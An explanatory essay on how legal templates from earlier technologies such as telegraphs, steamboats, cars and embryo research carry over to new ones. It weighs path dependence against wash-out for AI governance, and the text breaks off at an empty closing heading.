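# How regulatory frameworks carry over from earlier technologies, and how far they will bind the governance of AI

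## How rules written for one technology come to govern another

A regulatory template is a legal framework built for one technology and reused for another. In 1880 English judges ruled that an act about telegraphs also covered telephones. Treaties of the 1930s applied the rules for surface warships to submarines. In 2026 American officials, company heads and law professors proposed to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through bodies modelled on the regulators of aircraft, stockbrokers and nuclear reactors. Borrowing saves work because an old framework already has a vocabulary and often a staff. It also carries over assumptions about the older technology, and lawmakers may not notice these assumptions until they fail to hold for the newer one.

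The rules take three main forms. A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government body issues under powers a statute gives it. A precedent is a court decision that later courts follow in similar cases. A legislature needs a majority to change a statute, an agency has to go through a rule-making procedure to change a rule, and a court must wait for somebody to sue before it can change a precedent.

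### The five parts of a template

Any framework of this kind has five parts, and the rules for cars in Britain contain all of them.

| Part | What it settles | Cars in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The fact that brings something under the rules | Being a "mechanically propelled vehicle intended or adapted for use on roads" |
| Regulated party | Who has to comply | Drivers, registered keepers and manufacturers |
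| Duties | What they have to do | Drivers pass a test and hold insurance; keepers take older cars for a yearly inspection; manufacturers get new models approved |
| Institution | Who applies the rules | The Department for Transport and its agencies, with the police and the courts |
| Revision procedure | How the rules change | Parliament amends the Road Traffic Act; ministers amend the detailed regulations |

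Electric scooters met this trigger as soon as people in Britain began to buy them. A scooter has a motor and runs on roads, so its rider needed a licence, insurance and a registered vehicle, and private owners had no practical way to comply. Riding a private scooter on a public road was therefore an offence, even though the duties were written with cars in mind. In 2020 ministers used the fifth part of the template, amending the regulations to allow rental scooters in trial areas.

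A regulator's structure can also carry over without its duties. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which oversees them under a government commission. Unlike FINRA, the new body would receive developers' models up to thirty days before release and test them for dangerous capabilities. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), argue that FINRA is a poor precedent in one respect. No FINRA examination, they write, has ever turned up information that was itself a national security asset, while a body that tests frontier models would quickly produce such findings and so become a target for spies.

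### Four routes

The simplest way to apply old rules to a new technology is for a legislature to copy or extend its own earlier text. California amended its consumer privacy act to make clear that the act's protections cover personal information in the output of AI systems, as Curl and Rozenshtein explain in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Countries also extend rules by treaty. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 held submarines to the rule for surface warships, under which a captain may not sink a merchant vessel before securing the safety of its passengers and crew. The law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard use the case as a warning in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021). A submarine is too small to take extra people on board and cannot safely escort a captured ship to port, so navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. Both agreements still technically bind the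 countries that joined them. A rule can evidently remain law for decades with very little effect, so the age of a legal text is weak evidence that it influences conduct.

On the second route, an old definition already covers a new technology, so nobody writes a new rule. The British Telegraph Act of 1869 gave the Postmaster-General a monopoly on sending telegrams, and its definition of a telegraph covered any apparatus that sent messages "by means of electric signals". At the time this meant wires carrying Morse code. When the telephone arrived, the Edison company argued that an act could not apply to a process unknown when Parliament passed it. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported the company in an affidavit, now catalogued as *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*. Thomson had written an "exceedingly general" definition of the telegraph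 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and swore that even this was never meant to cover the instruments of Bell or Edison.

The court disagreed. In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880), Mr Justice Stephen accepted that Parliament had not been thinking of telephones, but held that its language was wide enough to cover future discoveries. The legislation gave companies powers to open streets and hang wires over highways, and Stephen thought it absurd that those powers should depend on how the electricity carried the message. He gave more weight to the law's purpose than to the leading expert's view of what a telegraph was. The ruling also reached beyond the original dispute. When a member of Parliament asked in 1898 whether any court had treated telephones as telegraphs for purposes other than the monopoly, the minister replied that the case had arisen over the monopoly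 but that the words of the judgment were "very wide" (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 March 1898 vol 55 c566*).

Definitions do not always extend to new technologies in this way. Crootof and Ard cite a 1916 federal case in Montana about a statute that let the government seize wagons used to carry liquor into prohibited areas. The court read "wagons" literally and did not apply the statute to a car, though a judge who looked to its purpose could have done so. The drafting probably explains part of the difference, since the telegraph definition described a function and the liquor statute named an object.

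An existing agency can also extend its remit to a new technology, so no new institution is needed. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 set up a licensing authority for work on embryos, at a time when every human embryo came from fertilisation. Cloning made it possible to create one by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. The government assumed that the act and its regulator covered embryos made this way. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, challenged that view in court and won in November 2001. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 January 2002 vol 379 c418W* (2002) records that the Court of Appeal unanimously restored the regulator's authority two months later.

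The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). Lord Steyn began from the principle that acts are generally "always speaking", so judges may apply them to present conditions unless Parliament was addressing an exceptional, particular problem. The Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* notes that cloning for purposes other than reproduction would have been effectively unregulated in Britain if the Lords had decided otherwise. The case turned on a definition, as the telephone case did, so the routes overlap. But the embryo authority already had licences and inspectors, so only the definition that triggered its powers had to be extended.

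Finally, courts can apply old rules by analogy when no existing text plainly fits. A legal analogy is the argument that the law should treat a new thing like an old one because the two are alike in the respects that matter. Which respects matter depends on the rule. Crootof and Ard suggest that a self-driving truck could reasonably count as a vehicle under a speed limit and as a servant when a court decides whether its owner must pay for a crash.

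Lawyers fight over these comparisons because the side whose comparison the court accepts usually wins the case. The company Aereo rented each subscriber a small antenna, which picked up television broadcasts and sent them to the subscriber's own devices. Three comparisons each described the service accurately but incompletely. Aereo's lawyers likened it to a home antenna with a video recorder, which earlier decisions had allowed. In 2014 a majority of the US Supreme Court likened it to cable television and therefore found that Aereo was infringing copyright. The dissenting judges likened it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which would have made the users responsible.

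A comparison that a court adopts early can settle much of how a new technology is governed. Some companies can now switch off customers' household appliances remotely, and courts have few established duties to apply if someone is hurt as a result. Crootof and Ard think such a company could plausibly be treated as a repossession agent, a public utility or a landlord, each of which has different obligations. They expect the first rulings to influence what companies build and what customers think they are owed.

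They also judge that lawyers and lawmakers overwhelmingly prefer stretching existing law to writing new law or rebuilding a regime. They base this on earlier legal scholarship rather than a count of cases, but the reasons are plausible. Extending an old rule takes little effort, and it lets people who disagree about first principles agree about the dispute in front of them.

### Templates and metaphors

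Once a template applies, it has legal force, so a regulator can refuse a licence and a court can award damages. A metaphor only suggests a template. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 metaphors for AI, including a product, a weapon, an alien, an animal and a new kind of electricity. Many point towards some body of law. Calling an AI system a product, for instance, suggests product-safety rules, which may miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the model.

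A metaphor can shift opinion at the margin, at least in an experiment, but its effect is much weaker than a statute's. The review describes a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read "virus" gave more weight to policies in the style of public health. A majority favoured law and order under both descriptions, but it was smaller under "virus".

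Metaphors matter more when a court or legislature adopts them. American law shields online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may enjoy some of that protection if a judge compares the chatbot to a search engine, but is liable for its answers if the judge regards the chatbot as their author. Disability advocates used the metaphor of the internet as a place to argue that American rules on access to "places" open to the public should apply to web "sites", which helped to make websites accessible. Crootof and Ard add that the same metaphor arguably kept advocates from thinking about the rest of the internet's infrastructure, where inaccessible practices became harder to change.

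The word "frontier" in "frontier model" is a metaphor too, and the review notes that it suggests a wild space with little organised oversight. Lawmakers who want to use the term have to specify what makes a rule apply. They usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

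### The question for AI

The 2026 proposals for governing AI drew on many precedents. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took the Federal Aviation Administration as a model in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Trump administration was considering a body like FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) started from the agencies for nuclear power, the environment and consumer finance in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. William Gruver (2026) looked to the financial regulation of the 1930s in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026) compared credit-rating agencies with the product testers of Underwriters Laboratories and preferred the testers.

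Few of these had become law. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, but the bills covered subjects as different as faked videos and biased hiring software. Legislation in Congress had largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on November 30 that this could change once the Democrats took control of both chambers in January. The principles in that headline come from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of them is to set "speed limits" on AI systems that improve their own successors. The term is borrowed from road traffic, but no detailed rules yet define such limits for AI.

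Amodei's June essay compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs "at least at the current stage", but allows that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. If lawmakers write rules for today's AI by analogy, how much of those rules will still shape the governance of far more capable systems? Such systems would exceed human experts at most intellectual work, including AI research itself, and so could transform the economy and government. Some parts of the rules may last longer than others. For example, a compute threshold could become outdated within a few years, while the agency that enforces it survives and takes on new duties.

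One view is that early frameworks bind later law through path dependence, meaning that earlier choices keep shaping outcomes even after the reasons for them have gone. The opposing view is that a large enough change in technology or politics soon overrides the original rules. The rules on common carriage, platform immunity, drug approval and nuclear licensing have all been applied to technologies that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote them, so their histories can be used to test both views.

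## The view that early frameworks bind later law

On this view, a first framework makes it harder for later lawmakers to choose a different one. They can still replace it, but they would have to retrain officials, upset businesses that relied on it and reopen old political bargains. So they often keep rules that they would not choose if they were starting afresh. The strong form of the view is lock-in, in which one event greatly narrows the outcomes that are still likely. Its opposite is wash-out, in which the effect of the first choice fades until the law is what it would have been without that choice.

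The standard account of path dependence in courts is *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) by the law professor Oona Hathaway. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens, 2016) reports that 186 law review articles had cited it. Hathaway describes three kinds of path dependence: increasing returns, evolutionary and sequencing.

### Three ways an early ruling can persist

A choice has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people make it. Railway gauge is an example. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, explains that new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another, because trains can then run straight through.

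Precedent has similar advantages for judges. A judge who follows an earlier decision avoids solving the problem again, and each such decision gives people more reason to expect that the next court will do the same. They buy property and make plans on that expectation. The earliest cases therefore matter most, although the judges who decide them cannot foresee how later courts will use them. Sourgens defends this kind of path dependence because it lets owners plan for years ahead. That defence also supports the binding view, since it gives people a good reason to keep a rule that nobody would now adopt.

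American baseball is an extreme case. In 1922 the Supreme Court exempted the professional game from antitrust law on the ground that staging baseball games was not interstate commerce. It later refused to exempt other professional sports, which made baseball's position hard to explain. When the player Curt Flood challenged the exemption, the Court called it an "established aberration" in *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972) but kept it. The majority reasoned that Congress had long accepted the exemption, so only Congress should remove it. Congress did so in 1998, but only for the employment of major-league players.

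Evolutionary path dependence concerns when law changes. Law adapts more slowly than society, so it is always somewhat out of date. Courts make small adjustments over long periods, and then a short burst of change, which Hathaway calls a punctuation, allows much larger ones. A framework that lawmakers adopt in such a burst may stay in place until the next one. Hathaway adds that these bursts are rarer in constitutional law, which can therefore drift further from current conditions.

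Manufacturers' liability followed this pattern. In 1842 an English court held that the driver of a mail coach, hurt when it broke down, could not sue the man responsible for its upkeep, because the two had no contract. American courts applied the same rule to manufactured goods for decades, with exceptions for especially dangerous products such as poisons. In 1916 New York's highest court let Donald MacPherson sue Buick over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer, and courts in other states gradually followed. If AI law is now in a burst of this kind, choices made in the next few years will matter more than those made in the decades after.

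Sequencing means that the order in which a group considers its options can decide the result. Suppose three judges rank three possible rules. One prefers A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each rule loses to another. Now suppose precedent stops the court from reconsidering a rule once it has lost. If the court first compares A with B, A wins but then loses to C, so C is the final winner. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A and C, the final winner is B.

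Two decisions on school busing come close to this in practice. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled on measures from Washington and California that restricted the busing of pupils to integrate schools. One majority struck down the Washington measure, a different majority upheld the Californian one, and a third thought the two cases were indistinguishable. Stearns (2013), in *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect*, points out that if the cases had come one after the other, the outcome would have depended on their order. If the Court had decided the Washington case first, the judges who saw no difference would have followed that precedent and both measures would have fallen, whereas both would have survived if the California case had come first. The Court avoided this problem only because it decided both cases on the same day.

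Judges can resist this by voting strategically, as Stearns accepts, but then they have to bend legal doctrine to reach the result they want. Courts also limit who may sue and when, which makes it harder for campaigners to choose the order in which cases are heard. Campaigners can still influence that order. Hathaway's example is the series of lawsuits through which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, prepared the ground for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. An AI company that wants courts to treat chatbots like search engines would likewise benefit from having its most sympathetic case heard first.

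### How quickly a first ruling fades

A simple model helps separate lock-in from wash-out. An urn holds one ball for analogy A and one for analogy B. In each case the court draws a ball at random, follows that analogy, puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. If the first court follows A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B, so A's chance in the next case is 2/3. If every later court uses the same procedure, A's expected share of the balls stays at 2/3. In any single run the share can settle anywhere between zero and one, but A ends up with the majority with probability 3/4.

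Now suppose that judges decide a fraction m of the later cases on the merits, and that the merits always favour B. If A's share of the balls is s, the next case adds an A ball with probability (1 − m)s. When that case brings the total to k balls, A's expected share becomes s(1 − m/k). Multiplying A's starting share by the factor (1 − m/k) for each total from k = 4 onwards gives its expected share after any number of cases.

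| Fraction of cases decided on the merits (m) | A's expected share after 1 case | After 10 cases | After 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 59% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 34% | 4% |

After 1,000 cases, A keeps about 57% of the share it had after the first case if m is 0.1, but only about 6% if m is 0.5. The early ruling is the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the weight that judges give to how well an analogy fits. The same would apply to legislators choosing between the two analogies.

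The number of cases matters too. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, uses urns of this type to distinguish outcomes that depend on history from long-run equilibria that do. For any m above zero, A's expected share eventually approaches zero, so the first ruling has no effect on the equilibrium. But the decline can be very slow. A's expected share takes about a million cases to fall to half its level after 1,000 if m is 0.1, and about 4,000 if m is 0.5. A question that reaches a country's highest court ten times in a century may never get past the early part of the process, even if the judges care a good deal about fit.

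The model leaves out legislatures, which could empty the urn with one statute, and it holds m fixed, although precedent may itself lower m. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, a judge who sees nothing new in a case has less need to justify the decision, and so has fewer chances to notice that conditions have changed.

Some evidence suggests that precedent constrains judges less than the binding view assumes. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave real judges a case in which they varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the earlier decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent but not the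 defendant's characteristics.

Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries, who spent up to 55 minutes on an international criminal appeal. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, and the effect was no stronger in common-law countries, where precedent officially counts for more.

Irrelevant facts influenced the judges, so the experiments do not show that they decided by how well the analogy fit instead. In the urn model, cases decided by sympathy for one side would work like coin tosses, which gradually weaken the first ruling's influence without favouring the better analogy. The experiments also left out much of what gives a precedent its force. Each judge saw a single precedent in a criminal matter, no industry had organised itself around the ruling, and no higher court would reverse a judge who ignored it.

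### What holds a framework in place outside the courts

Agencies can become slower to change their own rules as procedures and legal risks accumulate, a process known as ossification. An American agency that wants to issue a major regulation usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the serious objections and send an analysis of costs and benefits to the White House. Opponents can then sue. Together these steps can take years, and an agency that expects a lawsuit may leave an outdated rule in place.

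Agencies must follow much the same procedure to repeal a rule, so ossification also protects existing rules from deregulators. In 1981 the federal road safety agency withdrew a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not given adequate reasons. Statutes are also hard to change, a problem that the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier describe as stickiness.

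Firms and professions also organize themselves around a rule, and these arrangements may outlast it. Page takes an example from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. During the Second World War, American wage controls prevented employers from attracting workers with higher pay but allowed them to offer better benefits, so many began to provide health insurance. Unions and workers came to expect it, and the health-care system that developed catered to firms, which made employers' plans more attractive and individual plans less so. The wage controls ended soon after the war, but working Americans still usually get their insurance through employers.

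Page warns against explaining this history by increasing returns alone. The controls started the process by closing off an alternative, and Page thinks such constraints are often the real cause of path dependence. An AI rule that few people now regard as fundamental could have the same effect. For instance, a law requiring outside audits of frontier models would create auditing firms with staff, methods and an interest in keeping the requirement.

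Lawmakers spread a framework further when they copy its definitions. Once several laws share a definition, a legislature that changes its own version leaves companies with two to follow. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold later that year in SB 53, its law on frontier models. The order was revoked less than two years ago, so it is too early to tell whether the threshold will last.

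### Entrenched analogies

Crootof and Ard give two reasons why a poor analogy may survive even after its faults are obvious. People may value a stable rule more than a better one. The rule also influences how the technology develops, so the technology may come to suit the rule. Their example is cryptocurrency, which regulators could treat as a currency, a security or a commodity. Each classification would encourage some products and discourage others, and later regulators would have to deal with the products that survived. They think the danger is greatest when people have not yet settled on what a new technology is for.

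An analogy can also end up serving the opposite purpose from the one its first users intended. In 1996 the activist John Perry Barlow described cyberspace as a separate place to argue that governments had no authority there. American courts later treated cyberspace enough like a place to apply trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property. They used the rule against spam email, but it also created liability for useful programs that collect information from websites. Some scholars whom Crootof and Ard cite argue that the metaphor helped bring private property rules into parts of the internet that people had once shared.

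Metaphors may have effects long before a court adopts one. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas distinguishes five stages at which they can influence policy:

- **Innovation.** The phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
- **Research.** Comparisons between software code and legal texts encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to society.
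- **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigners who emphasised terrible injuries helped to win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
- **Policymaking.** Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates about nanotechnology.
- **Legislation and court decisions.** In the mid-2000s American courts tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials in disputes over censorship.

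If metaphors matter at all five stages, much of the path may already be fixed by the time a legislature votes. But these histories are weak evidence that metaphors caused the outcomes. Engineers may have stayed with electric cars for other reasons, and people often choose a metaphor because it suits a policy they already favour.

### The beast and the virus

*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) returns to an experiment, first run between 2008 and 2011, that tests whether describing crime as a "beast" or a "virus" changes how people think a city should respond to it. Participants read a report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city, and then said what the city should do. The statistics were the same whichever metaphor the report used.

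In one of the original experiments, 71 percent of participants who read about crime as a "beast" proposed more law enforcement, compared with 54 percent of those who read about it as a "virus", as The Stanford Daily reported. In a version with more vivid wording, 56 percent of those who read about a virus still chose enforcement, according to Discover's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*. A majority therefore favored enforcement under both metaphors. Few participants noticed the metaphor's influence. Only 15 of 485 picked it out as the most important part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics.

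Another laboratory repeated the work and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky traced much of the disagreement to one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (pure social reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated these at 59 in the earlier research but at 37 in 2014. When the two psychologists counted neighbourhood watch as reform, the effect reappeared in a new sample of 526 people and in the one experiment from the other laboratory that was large enough to detect it.

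The earlier finding is fragile because it depends on how researchers classify one answer, so a further experiment deserves more weight. In that experiment, 521 people chose between only two policies, street patrols and educational reform, and the metaphor again made a difference. The effect is probably real but small. In the earlier five-option experiments, the effect sizes were 0.15 and 0.17, on a scale where 0.1 conventionally counts as small and 0.3 as medium.

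The participants also answered within minutes of reading a single metaphor and heard no one argue for another, whereas legislators usually hear rival comparisons for months. The experiment is good evidence that a metaphor can shift opinion, but we cannot learn from it whether the shift lasts. That requires statistics on how long actual policies survive.

### Locking in a bad order

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, sees path dependence as a reason for caution in regulating AI. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 percent, but argued that "regulation invites path dependency" and that nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to take large steps. It is unclear, for example, whether AI companies will come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, the monopoly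 that once dominated American oil refining.

Ball worries that early rules could aim at the wrong problem, use the wrong tools or empower the wrong institutions. A government preoccupied with AI systems that escape human control might neglect the concentration of power in a few companies. If its rules also made it hard to release open models, which anyone can download and run, they would remove a possible check on those companies and help bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Ball admits that open models might prove harmful. That uncertainty is part of the case for waiting, because a legislature may be unable to undo a mistaken rule.

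Ball still supports some regulation. Ball opposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California considered in 2024, but supported SB 53 a year later, after seeing what new "reasoning" models could do. Ball also favours measures that would be useful in many possible futures, such as requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their customers and orders. This would make it harder to build a biological weapon, with or without AI.

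The argument for waiting depends on strong lock-in. If the effects of early rules fade quickly, a mistaken statute leads to some years of wasted compliance and perhaps some lost innovation, so there is much less reason to wait. But strong lock-in is also a reason to worry about waiting, because companies and customers build around the absence of a rule just as they build around a rule. Crootof and Ard point to a political imbalance. An industry has every reason to organise and overturn a decision that wrongly treats its safe technology as dangerous. But the people harmed by a decision that wrongly treats a dangerous technology as safe are often scattered and poorly organised, so that mistake is less likely to be corrected.

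## The view that early frameworks are soon overtaken

Many early rules have had little lasting effect because legislatures repealed them, officials stopped enforcing them, or the activity they governed died out. People who expect the same of today's AI rules think first frameworks usually end this way, and that a technology as disruptive as AI will speed up the process. They can accept that laws are hard to change, as long as the pressure to change them eventually grows strong enough.

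### Laws that followed disasters

American steamboat law went through three versions in 33 years, each after many deaths. Steamboats of the 1830s raced one another for passengers, and their boilers often exploded. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers dead or missing. Later that year Congress passed an act that required owners to have their boats inspected but let each inspector decide what counted as safe.

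In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat on the Hudson. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much stricter act that listed the permitted boiler materials and required pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, and an estimated 1,700 died. The boat was running with a badly repaired boiler in breach of the 1852 act, so the problem this time was enforcement. In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service.

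A scandal can have the same effect without a single deadly event. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published early in 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Public outrage led Congress to pass the Meat Inspection Act by the end of June, which required continuous federal inspection of slaughterhouses and packing plants. A weaker food and drug act became law on the same day as the meat act, and Congress tightened it only after later drug disasters.

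If AI law develops in this way, the rules of 2025 and 2026 may last only until the first AI disaster. Hathaway's short bursts of legal change, which earlier supported the view that early frameworks last, would then support the opposite view, because the next burst could undo whatever lawmakers chose in the last.

But the later steamboat acts built on earlier ones. The 1852 act, whose official title began "An Act to amend an act", rewrote the duties but applied to the same vessels as the 1838 act, those "propelled in whole or in part by steam". It also left inspection to local officials, a weakness that persisted until 1871. The inspection service created that year no longer exists, but the US Coast Guard has inherited its responsibilities.

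The meat law also built on existing inspection. The Department of Agriculture had inspected meat, mainly for export, since the early 1890s, and Congress gave the wider job to the same department. The largest packers opposed the bill at first but supported it once they saw that inspection could restore trust in their products, and they secured a concession that taxpayers would pay for the inspections. Legislators in a hurry tend to use existing agencies and draft text and to bargain with existing companies, so after an AI disaster Congress might well begin with California's definitions.

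### Change without repeal

Law can also change while its text stays the same. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four forms of gradual change, following a classification Thelen published with Wolfgang Streeck in 2005.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, written for steam traction engines weighing up to fourteen tons, limited them to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Early motor cars came under the same restrictions until an act of 1896 gave them a limit of fourteen miles an hour. Some commentators blame the delay for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars, so a rule may affect an industry even after it is replaced.

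Layering means adding new rules to old ones. The British House of Lords was a hereditary chamber until 1958, when Parliament added peers appointed for life. Parliament later removed most of the hereditary members. The chamber's membership and role are now very different, though no single reform abolished the old chamber.

Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party put off moving parliamentary seats to the cities as people left the countryside. Rural votes therefore came to count for more than urban ones, which helped keep the party in power.

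Conversion means putting an existing rule to a new use. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a deliberately weak commission on equal employment. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the courts read the act broadly. This produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the most likely form of change depends on whether defenders of the old rule can block change and how much freedom officials have in interpreting or enforcing that rule.

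| | Little freedom to interpret | Much freedom to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Opponents of a bill in the US Congress have many chances to stop it. This suggests that Congress would be more likely to add to an early AI statute, or leave it unchanged while the technology changes, than to replace it.

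The two political scientists also note that much of the research on path dependence treats true lock-in as rare. In their view, a rule stays stable only while the people who benefit from it keep defending it, and those people can lose the support they need. Written rules are also never precise enough to cover every situation, so people always have room to apply them differently.

This is good evidence against the idea that laws keep doing what legislators intended. It is weaker evidence for wash-out, because the first choice can still affect the result. Drift leaves the old trigger in place. Japan's old electoral map became more important as the population moved, because it gave rural voters an advantage that a new map would have removed. Conversion requires an existing institution. Without the commission created in 1964, civil rights groups would have had no such officials to work with.

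American Social Security is a similar case. President Franklin Roosevelt chose to fund it from workers' contributions, partly to stop populist politicians from expanding it recklessly. His choice still mattered decades later, when that threat had passed, because it protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, the Cambridge law professor Bell (2013) argues that how far a rule can change depends on how deeply it is embedded, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. For example, Parliament could raise a speed limit without disturbing much else, but changing the definition of a motor vehicle would affect licences, insurance, registration and the approval of new models. Embedding is strongest when the organisation of the legal system also supports the rule.

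By this test, a compute threshold is easy to replace if it appears in only one statute, but not if auditors, insurers and other laws rely on it. Bell adds that path dependence affects whether the law intervenes in a problem at all.

### Rules that lose their subject

Steamboats and cars changed transport but left Congress and Parliament much as they were. Far more capable AI might change legislatures, companies and jobs much more. The main American law against job discrimination, for example, covers only employers with at least 15 employees. A large company that relied on AI agents and employed only a dozen people would fall outside it, even if the law had not changed. Rules on hiring software would seldom apply if companies hired few people.

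Writers on long-term priorities draw practical conclusions from this view. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* describes one option for campaigners who expect transformative AI within years. They would give roughly no weight to effects after it arrives, so they would drop slow legislative and institutional work in favour of quick results, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter.

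People who agree on when AI will transform society can still disagree widely about the value of a law passed today, because that value depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose a law would normally work for 30 years, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that AI transforms society and ends the law's effect. The chance that the law is still working after t years is 0.9 to the power t, and adding these chances over 30 years gives an expected working life of about 8.6 years. If the law instead has an even chance of surviving the transformation, half of the remaining 21.4 years also count, and the expected life rises to about 19 years.

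Another reason to expect early frameworks to be overtaken is that AI systems may eventually do policy research themselves. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that these systems' work could far outweigh anything people do now about the later stages of that transition. It recommends more attention to the early stages, which are easier to predict and which only people living now can influence. Early changes also affect who holds power when the later ones arrive.

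In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects most rules written now for superintelligence to miss their target. Leicht argues that once human-level systems are widely used, voters will care more about AI and the technical path beyond that level may be clearer. But Leicht warns that governments could then be making rules for superintelligence amid mass unemployment or threats of war. Leicht would therefore work now on softening the shock to jobs, sharing access to advanced AI between countries and improving governments' ability to understand the technology.

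*AI & Policy 1/3*, an essay that uses British examples, also prefers institutions to detailed AI rules. It recommends regulators with expert staff, some independence from ministers and room to adapt. One of its models is the embryo authority whose powers the courts extended to cloning. It also favours laws that set a goal and leave the method open, as Britain's Climate Change Act does for carbon, and regular reviews like those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It concedes that lawmakers may design the wrong institutions, and that the evidence linking good institutions to good decisions may be too weak.

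Policies that support cooperation between rivals may also last. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh traced the effects of policies through several possible futures and was confident in only a few of the policies. One is a joint committee of Congress to investigate how quickly AI might advance. Another is a register of AI chips, which would help the United States and China check that neither was breaking an agreement to slow down. Marsh wants to start planning for such a deal soon, since verification will become harder as the number of chips grows and China makes more of its own.

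Much of the binding view holds even under these proposals, because a regulator that survives keeps its staff, its powers and usually some of its definitions. Leicht also expects much of this decade's "legislative baggage" to apply even to the most advanced systems, with paradoxical effects.

A faster transformation could also make early rules matter more. If AI research suddenly accelerates before AI has changed much else, Forethought expects the first far more capable systems to arrive in a world whose main institutions look much like today's. Early rules would then still be in force when they mattered most, even if they disappeared soon afterwards. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that some effects might last much longer, for instance if AI systems enforced the rules.

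### A moving target

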